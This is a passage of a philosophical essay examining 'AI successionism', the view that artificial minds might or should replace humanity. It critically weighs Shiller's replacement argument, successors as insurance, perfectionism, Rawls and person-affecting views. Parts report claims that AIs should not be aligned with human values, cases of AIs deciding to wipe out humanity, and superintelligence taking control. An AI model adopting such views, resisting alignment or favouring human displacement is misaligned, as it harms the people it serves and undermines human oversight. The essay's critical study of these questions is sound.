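Shiller argues only briefly that artificial successors would also be conscious. Engineers are getting better at reproducing what neurons do, and our actions seem to result from interactions between neurons, so we should eventually be able to build creatures that act as we do. When animals behave as we do because of similar brain processes, we conclude that they have similar experiences. Shiller thinks there would be considerable pressure to conclude the same about artificial creatures, though he admits that the question is open.

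Second, he assumes that leaving out our worst traits will be comparatively easy. Evolution preserved whatever helped our ancestors survive, even if it made them miserable. That is why we grow frail and die, want things we cannot have, and treat outsiders cruelly. An intelligent being need not have these traits, and he expects that designers could choose not to pass them on.

### From not harming the future to benefiting it

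These assumptions concern what we could do. To conclude what we should do, Shiller starts from a principle most people accept, that we should not make ourselves better off if doing so leaves future generations worse off by far more, even if our choice also affects who will belong to those generations. This principle explains what seems wrong in the climate case. He argues that anyone who accepts it should also accept the one he needs, that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when we would have to give up comparatively little.

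One objection is that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them. Shiller answers that this distinction is hard to apply to people whose existence depends on our choice. Suppose one policy leads to a population whose lives contain 60 good years each, and another leads to a different population whose lives contain 80. The first policy does not lower anyone's well-being, because the people it produces would not otherwise have existed (the non-identity problem). If choosing it is still wrong, that must be because the overall level of well-being is lower. A duty not to choose the lower level is then also a duty to choose the higher one.

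Shiller doubts that it helps to say the first policy is harmful only if the world was already heading for 80. When the future depends so heavily on what we decide, there may be no fact about where it was heading before we decided.

He also points out that nearly every policy with large effects on the distant future does some good and some harm. If only harms gave us reasons, we would have to reject policies that did far more good than harm, so we have to give some weight to benefits. This second argument is weaker, because benefits can justify the harms that come with them even if we have no duty to produce benefits for their own sake. For example, we might think that the joys in a child's life make up for its pains, so that it is not wrong to have the child, without thinking that those joys are a reason to have one.

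The first argument is better, and it doesn't require the total view. If the next generation will be about the same size whether it is human or artificial, deciding between the two is a same-number choice, like the woman's decision whether to wait three months to conceive, and McMahan's objection about extra people doesn't apply.

Shiller compares his conclusion to the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that prospective parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they can expect to have the best life. If an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, this principle seems to favour the artificial child. Shiller could have relied on it for most of his argument, but he wanted to count the benefits to all later generations, not just the next one.

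Suppose that each member of the last human generation loses 5 units of well-being by not having human children. The same number of artificial successors then live 160 good years each, where human children would have lived 80. If a good year is worth one unit, each successor in the first generation gains 80 units, 16 times what each of the last humans lost. Only the last human generation bears the loss, so after a hundred generations of the same size, the total gain is 1,600 times the loss.

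By the same arithmetic, the benefits to thousands of generations would far outweigh a loss of 500 units per person, which is far more than anyone could bear. Only Shiller's separate refusal to allow force keeps the argument from implying that people must make such sacrifices.

The last step in his argument is that land, energy, raw materials and effort are limited, so whatever we use to sustain human beings we cannot also use to sustain artificial ones. He thinks artificial creatures could live better lives and need less, and concludes that we should give them the resources and let humanity die out. His appeal to their lower needs is more controversial than it looks. If we use the savings to make more of them, the successor population is larger than the human one, and the comparison with the waiting mother no longer fits. To count the extra lives as a gain, we would need the total view after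 all, or something like it.

### Imperfection, enhancement and diversity

One of the three objections Shiller considers is that our imperfections make our lives better, because a life in which we got everything we wanted would be shallow. He agrees that overcoming obstacles adds to a life, but he thinks it very unlikely that we happen to have exactly the right obstacles. We don't consider ourselves lucky to be prone to cancer, and we don't teach children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more when they achieve it. If some limitations do improve a life, we could build them into artificial creatures, including romantic insecurities or an eventual death.

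This is a good reply if the worry is about how much well-being artificial lives would contain, but it is less comfortable to imagine carrying it out. A person with a gambling problem can blame bad luck, but an artificial creature with the same problem could ask its makers why they gave it one. They would have to say that the struggle was good for it, and we would hardly accept that answer from a parent.

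The second objection is that we should improve human beings instead of replacing them. Medicine may cure our diseases and delay death, and genetic changes may make us less cruel. Shiller replies that it will probably be easier to start from scratch. Nobody designed our bodies to be easy to repair, and our characters result from such complicated interactions between genes and environment that removing one fault may cause another. Even perfected humans would need food and a great deal of space.

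He may be right that starting again would be easier, but it would do nothing for Ana, whereas a treatment that gave her a healthier body and a calmer temper would help her. We treat a sick child even when it would be cheaper to have another. The point about food would also no longer apply if people could become digital, as those who hope to merge with machines expect.

The third objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world and should be preserved for the same reason as gorillas and blue whales. Shiller agrees that filling the Earth with identical artificial creatures, however happy, would be a loss. But he answers that designers could produce far more variety than exists among humans, who all share much the same bodies and goals. Humans have also greatly reduced natural diversity, and a thriving artificial population might need only part of the planet and let the rest return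 to nature. He adds that it may be unfair to create beings who are worse off merely to make the world more diverse. If diversity does require some humans, a token number in small communities would probably be enough.

The last two replies do not fit together well. By Shiller's own account, humans in these communities would have worse lives than the artificial creatures around them, and we would create each new generation of humans for the sake of diversity. If that is unfair, there should be no token population. If it is acceptable because their lives are still good, it is hard to see why a larger human population would be unfair.

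His remarks about nature raise a similar problem. In a footnote, he says replacing all animal life on Earth would be about as plausible, since wild animals suffer so much. If so, letting the rest of the planet return to nature would not be an advantage of replacing us.

### How much of the thesis survives its limits

Shiller rules out force and suicide, so extinction would have to come about through fewer human births, and nobody's claim to continued existence would be outweighed. He also allows anyone to have natural children, and he expects the last humans to have the company of their artificial offspring.

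Voluntary choices about children probably could not cause human extinction. If Shiller's argument convinced 99 percent of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people, the remaining 1 percent would still number about 83 million, roughly the population of Germany. Humanity would not die out if they and their descendants had enough children to replace themselves. Extinction would require nearly everyone in each generation to agree, including people whose religion or temperament makes them want large families. Shiller does not discuss whether governments could pay people to remain childless or campaign against human births. If they could not, his call to engineer our extinction amounts to advice that many individuals will ignore.

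The gentle version also depends on ageing, because if people stop having children, humanity disappears only when the last generation dies. Shiller himself calls ageing and death a tragedy to which we have become numb. If medicine could halt ageing, the last human generation might live for thousands of years and continue to use the land and energy that he wants to give to artificial creatures. To complete the replacement, someone would then have to override these people's claims to go on living, either by withholding treatment they wanted or by killing them.

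If we also keep a small human population for diversity, "extinction" is no longer the right word. The remaining claim is that, when we decide what kind of beings should come after us, their prospects for a good life matter more than whether they are human, and that this may be a reason for many people to have artificial children. That claim is still surprising, but it is compatible with a future in which hundreds of millions of humans live beside artificial minds for as long as they like.

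Shiller accepts that some readers will take his argument as a reason to reject one of its premises. He thinks they could deny that conscious artificial minds are possible or that we could recognise them, say that something about us is irreplaceable, or hold that we owe little to future generations. Someone could also accept all of his premises and conclude only that we should have fewer human children, since the limits he places on his argument allow for nothing more.

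### Successors as insurance

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça defend artificial successors, though they regard human extinction as a tragedy and do not claim that replacing us would be good. As Erler summarises it, their article *Human Extinction and AI* (2024) treats successors as an insurance policy. If runaway climate change or an uncontrollable pandemic were about to kill everyone, we could leave behind artificial beings that carried on some of what we value.

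If humans will die anyway, creating successors does not compete with anyone's claim to go on living. The successors would not compensate the people who die, but they might offset part of the loss, since a world with good lives in it seems better than an empty one. Even some people who would never give up a living person for a better-off being could accept that.

Erler doubts that creating successors as insurance against extinction is wise, because the money and effort might do more good if we spent them on preventing extinction. Successors would also be a poor defence against one of the main dangers, a hostile superintelligence, because it could interfere with the plan to create them. Lavazza and Vilaça answer that a network of successors might be ready by then and able to resist. Erler replies that if we could build friendly AI strong enough to protect our successors from a hostile one,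 we could presumably use it to protect ourselves.

Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the superintelligence that destroyed us might itself be a tolerable successor. Erler thinks this unlikely. In the usual scenarios, such a system is a powerful tool without consciousness that pursues a badly specified goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine that infects everyone with cancer to find a cure as quickly as possible. Nobody designed that machine to have a good life or to appreciate anything, so there is little reason to expect it would.

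Erler grants that it would be irresponsible never to think about the worst case. A small investment in successors might be reasonable for the same reason that people write wills while still trying to stay alive. But the investment would be worthwhile only if the world after us contained something of value, which depends on what the successors are like.

### Whether a successor must be conscious

Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow for successors with no subjective experience. Erler explains how a person might survive as such a successor. On one well-known theory, a person survives as long as there is a strong enough chain of connections between their earlier and later memories, beliefs and desires. If such states are just ways of processing information, an unconscious machine could have them and might therefore be the same person. And if some things are good for us regardless of what we experience,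 such as knowledge, virtue or getting what we want, continuing in this form might even be good for the person.

Erler doubts that an existence without consciousness would be worth much. Suppose we could live much longer, but would spend the extra years like sleepwalkers, unaware of anything we did. We might learn everything in the encyclopedia, play the piano superbly and finish the novel we had started, though neither we nor anyone else would ever consciously read it. Erler thinks few of us would want those years. They seem to offer us almost nothing, even compared with having no extra years at all.

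He extends the thought to a whole world of powerful systems such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, each making constant progress in science or the arts while no conscious being notices. It is hard to see why anyone should want to create such a world, or give up anything for it. A defender could say that achievements are valuable in themselves. But in the cases that make this seem true, people usually care about the work, and in this world there is no one to care.

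Faggella considers consciousness essential in a successor, because without it the successor would not carry the flame. Shiller also lists consciousness among the traits we would need to reproduce. He calls it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether we had succeeded, but he thinks anyone who relies on this doubt is in a precarious position, since a better understanding of minds might remove it.

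How much the doubt matters depends on how we handle risk. Suppose a human child would have 80 good years, while an artificial child would have 160 if it is conscious and no well-being if it is not. On the total view, the artificial child is the better choice on average only if the probability that it is conscious is above one half. But if ten artificial children could live on what one human needs, they would have 1,600 good years between them if conscious, so a probability above 5 percent would be enough. If a thousand could, the required probability would drop to one in 2,000. With numbers as large as Bostrom's, the total view could favour replacing us with beings that are almost certainly not conscious.

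Nobody has to decide whether machines should replace us before finding out more. Bostrom estimates that a delay of ten million years loses less expected value than a rise of one percentage point in the chance that the future contains nothing good. By that standard, a few centuries of research into consciousness would lose very little. If humanity died out in favour of machines that turned out to experience nothing, there might be no one left to correct the mistake. Even someone who accepts the total view therefore has a strong reason to keep people around until we know whether the machines would be conscious, and possibly afterwards, in case the answer is wrong.

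### Whether its values must be worth having

A conscious successor could still be a bad one. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a machine that kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It makes no art, has no interest in philosophy, and does science only to make more paperclips. It erases the records of human history to use their atoms. The machine also fails the previous test, because it is not conscious.

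To see whether values matter separately, we can imagine that the machine is conscious and that every paperclip fills it with joy. If pleasure is the only thing good in itself, a galaxy of such machines would be better than any human civilisation so far. Many people will find that hard to believe. Singer's universe of billions who love, learn and write great music would be less persuasive if they enjoyed nothing but paperclips. People who react this way think it also matters what a being takes pleasure in.

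Shiller's argument requires the successors to have good values for a more practical reason. Aggressive and callous creatures would make one another miserable, so they would not have the excellent lives he promises. He therefore assumes that designers could make them caring, loyal and wise. He may be right about what a designer with complete control could do. But Russell's cancer machine does exactly what its makers asked for, with results they would not want, even though they did not mean to create anything cruel. Shiller's argument depends at least as much on his assumption that such faults will be comparatively easy to avoid as on his assumption about consciousness.

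According to Vox, some successionists believe that AIs could become our moral superiors, so it would be wrong to hold them back or even to align them with human values. This argument has some merit. If people in earlier centuries had fixed their descendants' values forever, they would have made acceptance of slavery permanent, and we can't be sure that our own values contain nothing as bad.

To call an AI our moral superior, we need a standard by which it is better than we are. People who condemn slavery today can give reasons that a slaveholder could have understood, such as that enslaved people suffered as he would and loved their children as he did. If an AI's values were better than ours in a similar way, it should be able to give us reasons that we could come to accept. If it could give us none, we could not distinguish it from an AI with a worthless goal, such as making as many paperclips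 as possible.

The condition also makes violent replacement harder to defend. Sutton considers AIs that decide to wipe out humanity. Such AIs would be willing to kill billions of people who want to live, and most of us would see that as good evidence that their values were not worth having. A strict utilitarian might disagree if the killings made room for enough happiness. For anyone who believes that persons have a right not to be killed, a worthy successor would not take our place by killing us.

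### Who holds the view now

Faggella spoke at an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox found people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape the US government's AI policy. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

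Even there, people hoped for different outcomes. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Vox reporter Sigal Samuel that humans should merge with AI, though not everyone would make it through the change. A researcher from a large AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived. In line with Hanson's idea of kinship, he thought the human spirit would live on in some sense because developers have trained AIs on human writing.

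Samuel concludes that the view is not fringe and is becoming highly influential. Her evidence is mainly the guest list and public remarks by wealthy technologists. In 2015 the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of favouring his own species because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. The investor Marc Andreessen has listed effective accelerationists among his "patron saints". This evidence shows that some powerful people are sympathetic to the view or to similar ones, but not how many AI researchers hold it, since people attend events and praise movements for many reasons.

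The word "successionism" covers only some of those who expect posthumans to take over. Torres (2026) objects in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the term leaves out people who want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves.

Others expect AI to take control but do not welcome it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone building AI at a major company who thought humanity would end up permanently under the rule of a superintelligence, ideally a benevolent one. He said this was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying. He saw it as the lesser evil, whereas a successionist would welcome it.

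Jan Kulveit suggests in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that the view spreads partly because it makes people feel better. People who work on AI and also believe it may be disastrous are under some strain, which they can relieve by deciding that the risk is small, that it is better for good people to build the technology first, or that being replaced would not be so bad. Ideas that dwell on human failings make the last of these easier to accept. Kulveit may be right about some people's motives, and Shiller has an equally unflattering explanation for his critics, who he thinks are attached to their own existence. But a comforting belief can still be true, and neither explanation shows whether replacement would be good.

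In an August 2014 post, Musk hoped that we were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but said that this was unfortunately becoming more likely. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and loads its main software. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* sets this post beside one from April 2025, in which Musk repeated that humanity increasingly appeared to be such a bootloader but no longer expressed the hope that it was not.

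In an interview with The Economist in 2026, Musk said it was hard to imagine a chimpanzee being in charge of humans, and that for the same reason humans might not stay in charge of AI. Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* reports that he put the chance of AI contributing to human extinction at 10 to 20 percent. He thought nobody could realistically stop the technology, so it was better to keep building it and hope.

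On 5 October 2026, he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) collects some reactions in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found the post terrifying and took it to mean that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines.

That reading goes further than the post does. Musk had once called this outcome unfortunate and now described it as a success, which he measured by how far superintelligence spreads, without mentioning how people would fare. But he did not say that humans should die or stop having children, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) notes that he still had concerns about AI safety. The metaphor does not imply extinction either, because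 a bootloader usually stays on the computer after it has done its work, although it no longer runs anything.

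## The view that a great project can justify the loss of persons

Musk measured success by how far superintelligence spreads, and someone can value that without expecting it to make anyone happier. The closest philosophical tradition is perfectionism, the view that excellence and achievement are good in themselves, whether or not anyone wants or enjoys them. Most perfectionists have excellent human lives in mind, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) also describes a "nonhumanistic" kind, which holds that great works of art and science have a value beyond any effect on people's lives.

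This can give a perfectionist a reason to replace Ana that the total view does not. If the new being has only 30 good years ahead, keeping Ana is better by 10 units on the total view. But suppose the new being would prove a theorem beyond any human mathematician. Anyone who thinks the theorem itself is worth more than 10 units, even if nobody enjoys it, has to rank replacing Ana above keeping her.

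### Nietzsche on the price of progress

Nietzsche (1887) reaches the subject through the history of punishment, in the *Second Essay* of *On the Genealogy of Morality*. He thinks historians are wrong to explain a thing's origin by its current use, because stronger powers keep taking things over and giving them new purposes. He adds that some of an organism's parts may waste away as the whole grows stronger. He concludes that real progress always requires the sacrifice of many smaller powers, and that we can measure it by how much is sacrificed. He writes that "humanity as a mass sacrificed to the prosperity of the one stronger species" would be progress.

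Nietzsche writes in *On the Genealogy of Morality* that an advance can be measured by how much was sacrificed for it, and that sacrificing mankind so that a single stronger species of man could thrive would be an advance. He offers this as a point about historical method and does not tell anyone to make such a sacrifice. It is an odd measure, because the size of a sacrifice shows only how much was lost. A war that achieves nothing can kill as many people as a war that ends slavery. To judge whether the loss was justified, we would have to know what was good about the stronger species, and strength alone does not seem to be enough.

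Nietzsche had put the thought differently in an earlier essay, which Rawls (1999) quotes in *A Theory of Justice*. He says there that humanity's task is to produce great individuals, and that your life gains its highest value when you live for the good of the rarest specimens. This is advice that a reader can ignore. Someone who gives up her career to support a brilliant composer chooses to follow it, whereas the mass of humanity in the *Genealogy* has no choice.

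The encyclopedia calls the extreme form of this view the "superman" version. It gives absolute weight to the excellence of a few people, such as Socrates or Goethe, and none to everyone else's. It would give Ana no weight unless she were a genius, and perhaps none even if she were. If artificial minds came to surpass Goethe as far as he surpassed his neighbours, the same reasoning would give him no weight.

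### Hurka's more moderate version

In *Perfectionism* (1993), the philosopher Thomas Hurka defends a theory of human nature in which rationality has a central role, and he finds value in beliefs and actions that embody rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that each of us should pursue the greatest development of all human beings at all times, giving other people's development the same weight as our own.

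But a theory can count everyone and still allow some people to be sacrificed for others. The encyclopedia notes that a purely maximising perfectionism could in principle require us to sacrifice people with little potential for people with great potential. How easily it would require this depends on how it adds up achievements. Suppose Ana would achieve 10 units in the rest of her life and the new being would achieve 20. If we simply add, the new being is worth two people like Ana. On another version, each additional unit in a life counts for more than the one before. If a life's value were the square of its achievement, for example, Ana's would count as 100 and the new being's as 400, and it would be worth giving up three people like her to create the new being.

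Hurka (2021), in an encyclopedia entry also called *Perfectionism*, points out that a perfectionist theory will favour liberty if it counts autonomy among the good states. That would be a reason not to run Ana's life for her, but a weaker reason not to end it, because the new being could be autonomous too, and for longer. Her autonomy would protect her only if others had to respect it, rather than produce as much autonomy as they could. A perfectionist can require this by adding constraints from another part of morality, but then the constraints protect Ana, rather than the perfectionism.

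A theory based on human nature may also be of limited use to someone who wants machines to replace us, because an artificial mind's achievements would count only if it shared the part of our nature that matters. A machine might be rational, but a perfectionist who cared about our bodily capacities could give it much less credit. Replacement is easier to argue for from a list of goods, such as knowledge and beauty, that doesn't mention human beings.

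### Rawls's objection

Rawls asks us to imagine people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing their own talents, social position or idea of a good life. He calls this the original position. One rule they might consider is to maximise human excellence. A strong enough version of this rule would imply that Greek philosophy and art justified slavery, if the Greeks could not have produced them without it.

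Rawls thinks the choosers would reject this rule. They know they may have religious or moral commitments that they cannot put at risk, and they share no standard of excellence for settling disputes. Any of them might turn out to be someone whose freedom stood in the way of a higher total.

He thinks that people's activities differ vastly in value, and that some people's work is often unquestionably better than others'. But people are entitled to equal liberty because each has a coherent set of aims and a capacity for a sense of justice. So Ana can admit that the new being would be a far better scientist than she is, and her claim to go on living is no weaker for it.

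Maximising excellence could lead to fairly equal rights if giving more resources to the most talented produced smaller and smaller gains. A perfectionist might hope for this, but Rawls sees little reason to expect it. He thinks the contribution of the most talented might keep growing indefinitely, in which case the best way to increase total excellence could be to give nearly everything to a few people.

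One can object that people in the original position, who don't know their own idea of the good, are bound to reject any rule based on one. Rawls largely concedes this. He says we could reach perfectionism by supposing that they already accept a duty to advance knowledge and the arts, but he thinks this would drastically change the original position. His argument therefore gives us a reason to think that we could not fairly ask people to live under a rule that might sacrifice them, but it does not prove that no achievement is worth a life.

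He finds moderate perfectionism, which weighs excellence against other moral principles, much harder to refute. He mainly objects that standards of excellence are too unsettled to guide public decisions. Some vagueness is probably tolerable when a city is deciding whether to build a museum, but it is far more worrying when the decision is about who will die.

### Generations that build for others

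A project that lasts for centuries seems to consume people's lives even if nobody is killed for it. In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Kant argued that human reason can develop fully only in the species, because a single person would have to live excessively long to learn to use all of it. Each generation therefore passes on what it has learned. Kant found it strange that earlier generations seem to work only for later ones, and that only the last will have the good fortune to live in the building the others worked on. He thought this was unavoidable if every person dies but the species does not.

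Kant was describing what he took to be nature's plan, to which earlier generations contribute unintentionally. He did not rank them below their descendants. *Kant, History, and the Idea of Moral Development* (Kleingeld 1999) explains that he thought people of every era are born with the same predispositions for using reason, and that later generations do better because they have better teachers, though each has to learn the basics anew. A designed successor might differ, since engineers could give it greater capacities from the beginning.

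The Russian writer Alexander Herzen objected more angrily in *From the Other Shore*, which he wrote around the failed revolutions of 1848. A speaker in the book asks whether we really want to condemn the living to be caryatids, the carved figures that hold up a building, so that others can one day dance on the floor above. He says that an infinitely distant goal is a trap, and that workers should at least have their wages or some pleasure in the work.

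Rawls considers such feelings natural but misplaced. Economic benefits can only pass to later generations, and he thinks that what nobody can change is neither just nor unjust. But how much a society demands can be unjust. People who did not know which generation they belonged to would agree to a rule under which poor generations save little and richer ones save more, until just institutions are secure. Every generation except perhaps the first would gain from it.

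This seems a good answer about saving, since people who inherit roads and vaccines can reasonably leave something for those who come next. Ana's case is different because the swap would take everything she has left, and Rawls requires the choosers to be able to accept their rule in good faith whichever generation they belong to.

Herzen's point about infinitely distant goals also applies more to replacement than to saving. Rawls's generations can stop saving for the sake of justice once they have reached their goal. But if Ana should make way for the new being because it is more capable, that being should make way in turn for a more capable one, and nobody would live in Kant's building for long as long as improvement remained possible.

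In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan tells his brother Alyosha about a general who had his hounds tear a serf boy to pieces in front of the boy's mother. Ivan refuses to accept any future harmony that requires such suffering. He asks Alyosha to imagine that he could make everyone happy at last, but only by torturing one small child to death. Alyosha says he would not agree, and that he cannot believe the people he did it for would accept happiness gained that way.

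Dostoevsky chose about the worst case he could think of, so Alyosha's answer does not show that a project is always wrong if people die for it. Many workers have died building large bridges, and we don't usually conclude that nobody should build them. But those workers took the job, while the child has no part in the plan except to suffer for it. The harmony that Ivan rejects is also a religious one, in which the dead rise again and the victim may embrace his murderer. Ivan thinks the mother can forgive the general for her own suffering but has no right to forgive him for her son's, so for Ivan, bringing the boy back to life would not be enough.

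Nikolai Fedorov, a librarian in Moscow, called on humanity to use science to resurrect everyone who had ever lived, and to settle other worlds to make room for them. He disliked the idea of progress because it encouraged the living to feel superior to the dead whose work they had inherited. His followers published these writings after he died in 1903.

Fedorov rejects the assumption that no one can compensate the dead. If his plan worked, Ana's death would only interrupt her life, and progress would benefit the people who had been sacrificed for it. Whether it could work depends on whether the person who came back would be Ana or just someone very like her, and nobody knows how to recover enough information about most of the dead to try. The plan is therefore a poor justification for killing anyone. Someone who took Fedorov seriously would also have good reason to keep the living alive, since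 each death would add another person to resurrect.

### Why projects need a future

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what we value depends on other people living after us. He asks you to suppose that you will live a normal lifespan, but that the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after your death. Although your own life would be no shorter, he expects that many people would lose heart in what they were doing, and that some of it, such as searching for a cure for cancer, might seem pointless.

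Scheffler's example shows only that Ana needs there to be people later, which isn't enough to support an argument for replacement. Even if her work matters only because others will follow her, that doesn't mean she owes them her place or has to leave early. It also matters who those people are. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, says that Scheffler's account is about preserving what people are attached to. Successors who did away with our languages and traditions would give Ana little more comfort than having no successors at all.

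Knutzen cares more about development. He takes up a remark by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because some of its long endeavours are incomplete. Art has no point of completion, so we can only continue it. Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature, and later generations can get closer to that. Knutzen calls the value of getting closer progress-value, and thinks it is separate from well-being. If scientists a million years from now discovered how common intelligent life is, that would seem meaningful to him even if it made nobody better off.

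Knutzen considers the objection that cultural progress would be pointless if it did no one any good. It would be like people all over the world holding up lights in a pattern that would look beautiful from space, though nobody would ever see it or get anything from taking part. He replies that science, unlike the lights, has a goal worth reaching and can give meaning to the lives of those who take part. This is plausible, but the second part of the reply depends on there being people whose lives science makes meaningful.

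In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Masny (2025) questions whether Knutzen has identified the right reasons to prevent extinction. He argues that if meaning works in humanity's history as it does in a person's life, it gives us substantially different reasons. Knutzen does not claim to know how much weight progress should have against well-being, and he never argues that anyone should die for progress.

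### Whether success can be good for the dead

Even so, his account might seem to offer something to those who die along the way. Knutzen imagines a relay race that lasts several lifetimes. If the team eventually wins, the early runners win too, even though they have died. In the same way, scientists who died centuries ago might share in a discovery their work made possible.

The runners joined the team and wanted it to win. A slave who dug the silver that paid for an Athenian temple also contributed to the temple, perhaps more than some of the citizens who admired it, but it was not his project, so it would be strange to tell him that its completion was a success for him. The earlier generations Kant describes, who built without intending to, are probably closer to the slave than to the runners.

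Ana cares about her research. Suppose its completion would be as good for her as 10 more years of life. If she can finish it herself, or somebody else will finish it anyway, she gains nothing by dying. If only the new being can finish it, the swap gives her the equivalent of 10 years and takes away 40. She might care about it so much that its completion was worth 50 years to her, and then she would have a reason to sacrifice herself. But someone else's confidence that she felt this way would not give them a right to kill her.

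Knutzen adds that it would be narcissistic to care about humanity's achievements mainly because of our own small part in them. We can think it would be good for science to succeed regardless of our part in it. But then its success is an impersonal reason to continue, and no longer something we can offer the dead.

### Whether a successor could finish what we started

If what matters is that someone carries science further, it may not matter who does it. Knutzen writes only of other human beings continuing the work, but a machine that understood nature better than we ever could might seem an even better successor.

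Taking over a project requires some continuity of purpose. Masons began Cologne Cathedral in 1248, and their successors abandoned it in the sixteenth century. Builders finished it in 1880 with the help of a medieval drawing. Some of their supporters' motives, such as German national pride, would have puzzled the first masons, but the supporters still wanted to complete that church. If they had completed the building as a railway station instead, the original project would have remained unfinished.

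A successor would likewise need to share our goal, though it could have its own reasons for doing so. Alexander's paperclip machine might discover much of what scientists hope to learn, but it is hard to see this as completing science when the machine would use the results only to make paperclips. Nietzsche's claim that stronger powers give things new purposes is, if anything, a reason to expect our successors to use our work for their own ends.

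Work that is never complete, such as a musical tradition, would last only if the successors valued it. So whether humanity's work had continued would depend on which parts of it we thought mattered. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on what human extinction would consist in, makes the similar point that what we take humanity to be depends on what we value in it.

Some projects are meant to benefit people who are alive now. Replacing Ana with a successor, for example, would not complete the search for a cure for her illness. Knutzen says that feeding everyone is more urgent than sending another probe into space, but is not a reason to continue the human story, since an empty world contains no hungry people. He may be right, but the people we are trying to feed would not think we had succeeded if we let them die and replaced them with somebody who needed no food.

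### Chosen and imposed sacrifice

During the siege of Leningrad in the Second World War, several botanists at the city's plant institute starved to death while looking after a collection of seeds and grain that they could have eaten. Suppose instead that guards had locked them in and let them starve to save the collection. Most of us admire the botanists for what they did but would call the guards' act murder, even though the same people would have died and the same seeds would have survived.

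Nietzsche's advice to live for the greatest individuals fits the real botanists, as do Knutzen's idea of a shared achievement and Scheffler's claim that our projects depend on the future. Scheffler's claim helps to explain why someone might give up her life for seeds that only later generations would plant. All three views start from what a person cares about, so they can make her sacrifice reasonable, but they give nobody else a reason to force it on her. Knutzen admits that people have sometimes pursued science at the expense of others' worthwhile projects, and he treats such conflicts as a separate question of justice.

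Maximising perfectionism could justify the guards too. Only results count under this theory, so the botanists' consent matters only if it affects how much anyone achieves. Someone who wants to impose a sacrifice for a great work therefore needs this theory or one like it, and has to answer Rawls, who denies that a larger sum of advantages for many can outweigh sacrifices "imposed on a few". His objection does not apply to a person who gives up her own years for her own goal, because she imposes nothing on anyone else.

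Consent is also harder to get from humanity than from a group of botanists. If most people voted to make way for a greater intelligence, they would still be imposing that choice on those who voted against it. Rawls does not allow the state to tax people for an opera house just because opera is excellent. Those who want one can propose a tax, but nearly everyone has to agree to it. It would be odd to require less agreement before ending people's lives. Young children could not consent at all, and no one else has the right to consent for them, just as Ivan said the boy's mother had no right to forgive on her son's behalf.

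## The view that people who might exist have no competing claims

Philosophers who hold a person-affecting view conclude that if Ana lives and the being that would replace her never exists, nobody has a complaint. Even a young child who cannot consent to dying has a life to lose, but the being has nothing to lose unless someone makes it. The view runs into difficulty when one asks exactly whose interests count, though it sounds obvious at first.

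### Gains without anyone to miss them

In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) answered the common objection that utilitarianism obliges us to have as many happy children as possible. He took the utilitarian goal to be that everyone should be as happy as possible, which means that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. It does not require us to add people. He also held that whenever we have a duty, we must be able to say whose happiness is at stake.

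Narveson imagines a king who tells the people of Fervia that their general happiness is about to rise, because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon become part of the country. The average will go up, but no Fervian will be any happier, and he thinks the Fervians would be right to call this balderdash. The birth of a happy child raises the average in the same way. It does not make the child happier than before, because the child did not exist before.

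The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart wrote that he could not help preferring a universe of two million happy beings to one with a million equally happy beings. Narveson answers that population size is purely a matter of taste, unless it affects how happy the people in the population are. His answer is easier to accept for Smart's two universes than for Singer's, because one of Singer's is empty.

Comparing the new being with someone already alive shows what the argument implies for Ana. Suppose Ana and Ben, a small child, both need the only dose of a drug. It would give Ben 80 good years or Ana 40.

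| Individual | If Ana lives | If Ana dies | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 good years | none | Ana loses 40 if she dies |
| Ben, already alive | none | 80 good years | Ben loses 80 if Ana lives |
| The new being | never exists | 80 good years | nobody loses these years if Ana lives |

Ben and the new being would have equally long lives, but only Ben can lose his. If Ana gets the drug, Ben can complain that he has lost more than she would have, but if she survives because nobody makes the new being, no one exists to make that complaint.

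The legal scholar Matthew Adler has a method for ranking the outcomes in such a table. On his account, each person has a claim in favour of whichever outcome is better for them, and the claim is stronger if they have more to gain or are worse off to begin with. We then compare the outcomes by weighing the claims on each side. Ben's claim is stronger than Ana's on both counts, since he would gain more and has had less life so far.

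Adler developed this method for choices in which the same people exist in every outcome. To apply it to the swap, we have to decide whether existing can be better for the new being than never existing. If it can, the being seems to have a claim to 80 good years, which could outweigh Ana's claim to 40. If no such comparison is possible, only Ana has a claim.

A person-affecting view might survive even if existing can be compared with never existing. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, discusses the philosopher Melinda Roberts, who thinks that someone who never exists suffers a loss by missing a good life. She holds that a loss matters morally only if the person who bears it exists at some time in the outcome where they bear it. On this view, Ana's loss matters but the new being's doesn't. Roberts counts all losses to existing people but counts gains only when they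 prevent a loss that matters. Frick finds this ad hoc because her main reason for the difference is that the theory would otherwise give the wrong results.

### Three answers to whose interests count

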